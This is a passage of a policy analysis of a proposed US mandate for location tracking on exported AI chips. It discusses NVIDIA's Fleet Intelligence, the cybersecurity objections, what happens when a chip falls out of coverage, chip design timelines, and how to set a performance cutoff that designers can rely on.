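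Exporters now rely on their own impressions of customers, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows. Senators questioned Huang about its purchases, and Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts its contracts at $13.3 billion. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that NVIDIA would keep investigating. A working location check would have given the company better evidence.

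The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about Foster's account.

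NVIDIA's products are better evidence than a private conversation. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) dates a wider compliance programme to 30 November 2026. Under that programme, NVIDIA said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, to use the tool. In his statement to the Senate, Huang describes Fleet Intelligence as already deployed, but adds that no company can stop smuggling alone and takes no position on the bill.

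Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but it may be easier to fool than the pings in the bill. Parameter, an investor website, describes it as software on customers' machines that works out a location from network data, including internet addresses. A determined smuggler could disguise an internet address or isolate the machine from the network.

Another objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that American and allied customers buy the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate sensitive government systems or even disable them. To address this, the June text does not require kill switches, and it directs the department to put confidentiality and cybersecurity first when it considers improvements. It also sets no requirements for chips inside the United States. But if a manufacturer used the same firmware everywhere,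 those chips would still have the flaw.

### When a covered chip falls below the line

A chip can lose coverage because a frontier-indexed cutoff rises or because the Bureau amends its list. Under a sales limit, buyers who could not get the chip before can then order as many as the factory will make. Under a feature mandate, the change is slower and partly reversible:

| | Sales limit | Feature mandate |
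|---|---|---|
| Units sold while the rule applied | Stay with their buyers | Keep the feature, but the manufacturer may stop supporting it |
| New units of the same design | Available to the buyers the rule had excluded | May come without the feature |
| Units made before the rule began | Outside its reach | Have the feature only if firmware can add it |

Even with the feature built into a chip, pings are useful only if someone runs the servers, protects the keys, fixes security flaws and investigates chips that stop responding. If the manufacturer no longer has to do this and switches off the servers, every chip loses its location check, even if it still has all the necessary circuits. Nobody could then tell a smuggled chip from one whose owner had followed the rules.

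When the duty ends, a feature in silicon will probably remain in new units because removing it would mean changing a finished design, but a manufacturer can drop a firmware feature with an ordinary update. The bill relies mainly on software and firmware, so it would mainly produce the kind of feature that manufacturers are most likely to remove.

The bill partly covers chips made before the mandate, because it applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A dealer in Malaysia who sold a used H100 in 2028 would have to use an approved method, and could rely on audits if firmware would not work. If the Bureau had removed the H100 from its list by then, the dealer would have no such duty. The chip could still be valuable, since developers have typically kept using flagship chips for frontier training for about four years and for other work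 much longer.

### Silicon takes years and firmware takes months

Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, took just over three years to get from the start of the project into new cars, according to dates the company has published. Tesla hired the first team member in February 2016 and sent the design to the factory in August 2017. The first chips came back that December. Tesla made some changes, sent out a revised design in April 2018 and began production in July. The chip went into new cars in March 2019.

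Google was faster with its first AI chip, which it designed, built and put into its data centres in 15 months. That chip could run trained models but not train them, so it was simpler than a modern flagship. At the slower end, AMD began work on its Zen processor design in 2012 and sold the first Zen chips in 2017.

Changing an existing design takes less time than designing a new chip. Tesla needed about three months to get its revised design into production, though it had also spent four months testing and correcting the first version. A new security circuit might take longer, since engineers have to find space for it and test it for flaws.

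Firmware and software features can be added without manufacturing new chips. NVIDIA was requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence less than a year after announcing it. This is only one company's product, and NVIDIA had probably been developing it for some time before the announcement, but it suggests that the bill's one-year deadline is realistic for features that existing hardware can support. A feature that needed a new circuit would usually miss the deadline.

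### A three-year design and a moving cutoff

Suppose Congress replaced the borrowed category with a frontier-indexed cutoff at 30 percent of the TPP of the best chip, which is 42,000 with Rubin on sale. A designer expects the frontier to grow by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.6 each year. The range of possible cutoffs on the day the chip goes on sale depends on how far ahead the designer must decide:

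| Time from decision to first sale | Cutoff at 1.3 a year | Cutoff at 1.6 a year | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47,900 | 53,100 | 1.11 |
| 1 year | 54,600 | 67,200 | 1.23 |
| 3 years | 92,300 | 172,000 | 1.86 |
| 5 years | 155,900 | 440,400 | 2.82 |

The last column is (1.6/1.3)^t, where t is the time in years, so neither the 30 percent share nor Rubin's performance affects it. After three years, the highest possible cutoff is almost 1.9 times the lowest. A company that started designing a chip with a TPP of 120,000 today would not know whether the mandate would cover it. The uncertainty could be larger, because the TPP of NVIDIA's flagships has grown by a factor of about 1.69 a year since 2020. With 1.69 as the upper rate, the ratio after three years is 2.2.

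Under a sales limit, the designer can do little about this except aim low or accept the risk of losing a market, as NVIDIA did with the H20. A feature mandate offers a kind of insurance, since the designer can include the feature in case the chip needs it. If c is the cost of including it, L the loss from needing it and not having it, and p the chance that the chip will be covered, the feature is worth including when:

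p > c / L

If the feature cost $20 million and a covered chip without it would lose $1 billion in foreign sales (both figures are invented), including it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of coverage was above 2 percent. Uncertainty about the cutoff would therefore lead manufacturers to put the feature into more chips than the rule requires, which is wasteful for them but does not weaken enforcement. However, designers can include the feature only if they know what it must do. Under the June text, the specification would be harder to predict than the performance cutoff, because the department could announce an improved mechanism at any time in the two years after an assessment.

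### Giving designers a rule they can rely on

**Fixing the cutoff when a company commits to a design.** The company that begins its 120,000-TPP chip today would know at once that the chip was covered, because it is above the 42,000 cutoff, and advances in hardware over the next three years would not change this. But if the cutoff had risen to 172,000 by the time the chip went on sale, a competitor that committed to an equal chip then could leave the feature out. Officials would also need a date they could check. Foundries record when they receive a finished design, but Tesla's foundry received its design 18 months after work began, when the main decisions about the chip had already been made. An earlier date would have to come from the company's own files or from a register of planned designs, which companies could fill with chips they never meant to build.

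The agency could set a minimum notice period by publishing each new cutoff three years before it applied. Manufacturers would know the number in time, but the cutoff would always reflect the market of three years earlier. The 42,000 calculated from Rubin would come into force when the best chip had a TPP of between about 308,000 and 573,000, so a cutoff meant to be 30 percent of the best chip's TPP would be between 7 and 14 percent of it. That would do less harm under a feature mandate than under a sales limit. For firmware, six months to a year of notice may be enough where the hardware already has what it needs.

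If the rule covered a chip design for life, every new unit would need the feature until production ended, and the manufacturer would have to support the feature for some years after the last sale. An indexed cutoff could then rise and determine which new designs the mandate covers, without releasing older designs that fall below it. The added cost would be low because the company would already have paid to develop the feature and would mainly have to keep running the servers. The agency would have to define "design" carefully, or a company could change the memory on an old chip, rename it and sell it without the feature.

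A manufacturer could put the feature into a whole product family, meaning every chip that shares a basic design. Engineers would then not have to guess where the cutoff would fall, and development costs would be spread over more units. But the L4 server card and the RTX 4070 gaming card share a design, and the bill deliberately excludes gaming cards. Requiring the feature in both would put location tracking into home computers and give attackers many more targets, a larger version of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's concern. A narrower option would be to build the circuits into the whole family but activate them only in data-centre products.

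Lifetime coverage suits a feature mandate best because it prevents the most serious loss at little extra cost and needs no forecast. It does not help someone designing a new chip, so it would also need a notice period. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could give some notice by announcing each improvement as soon as an assessment ended and applying it up to two years later. That should be enough time to revise an existing chip, but a completely new one would take about a year longer on Tesla's timetable.
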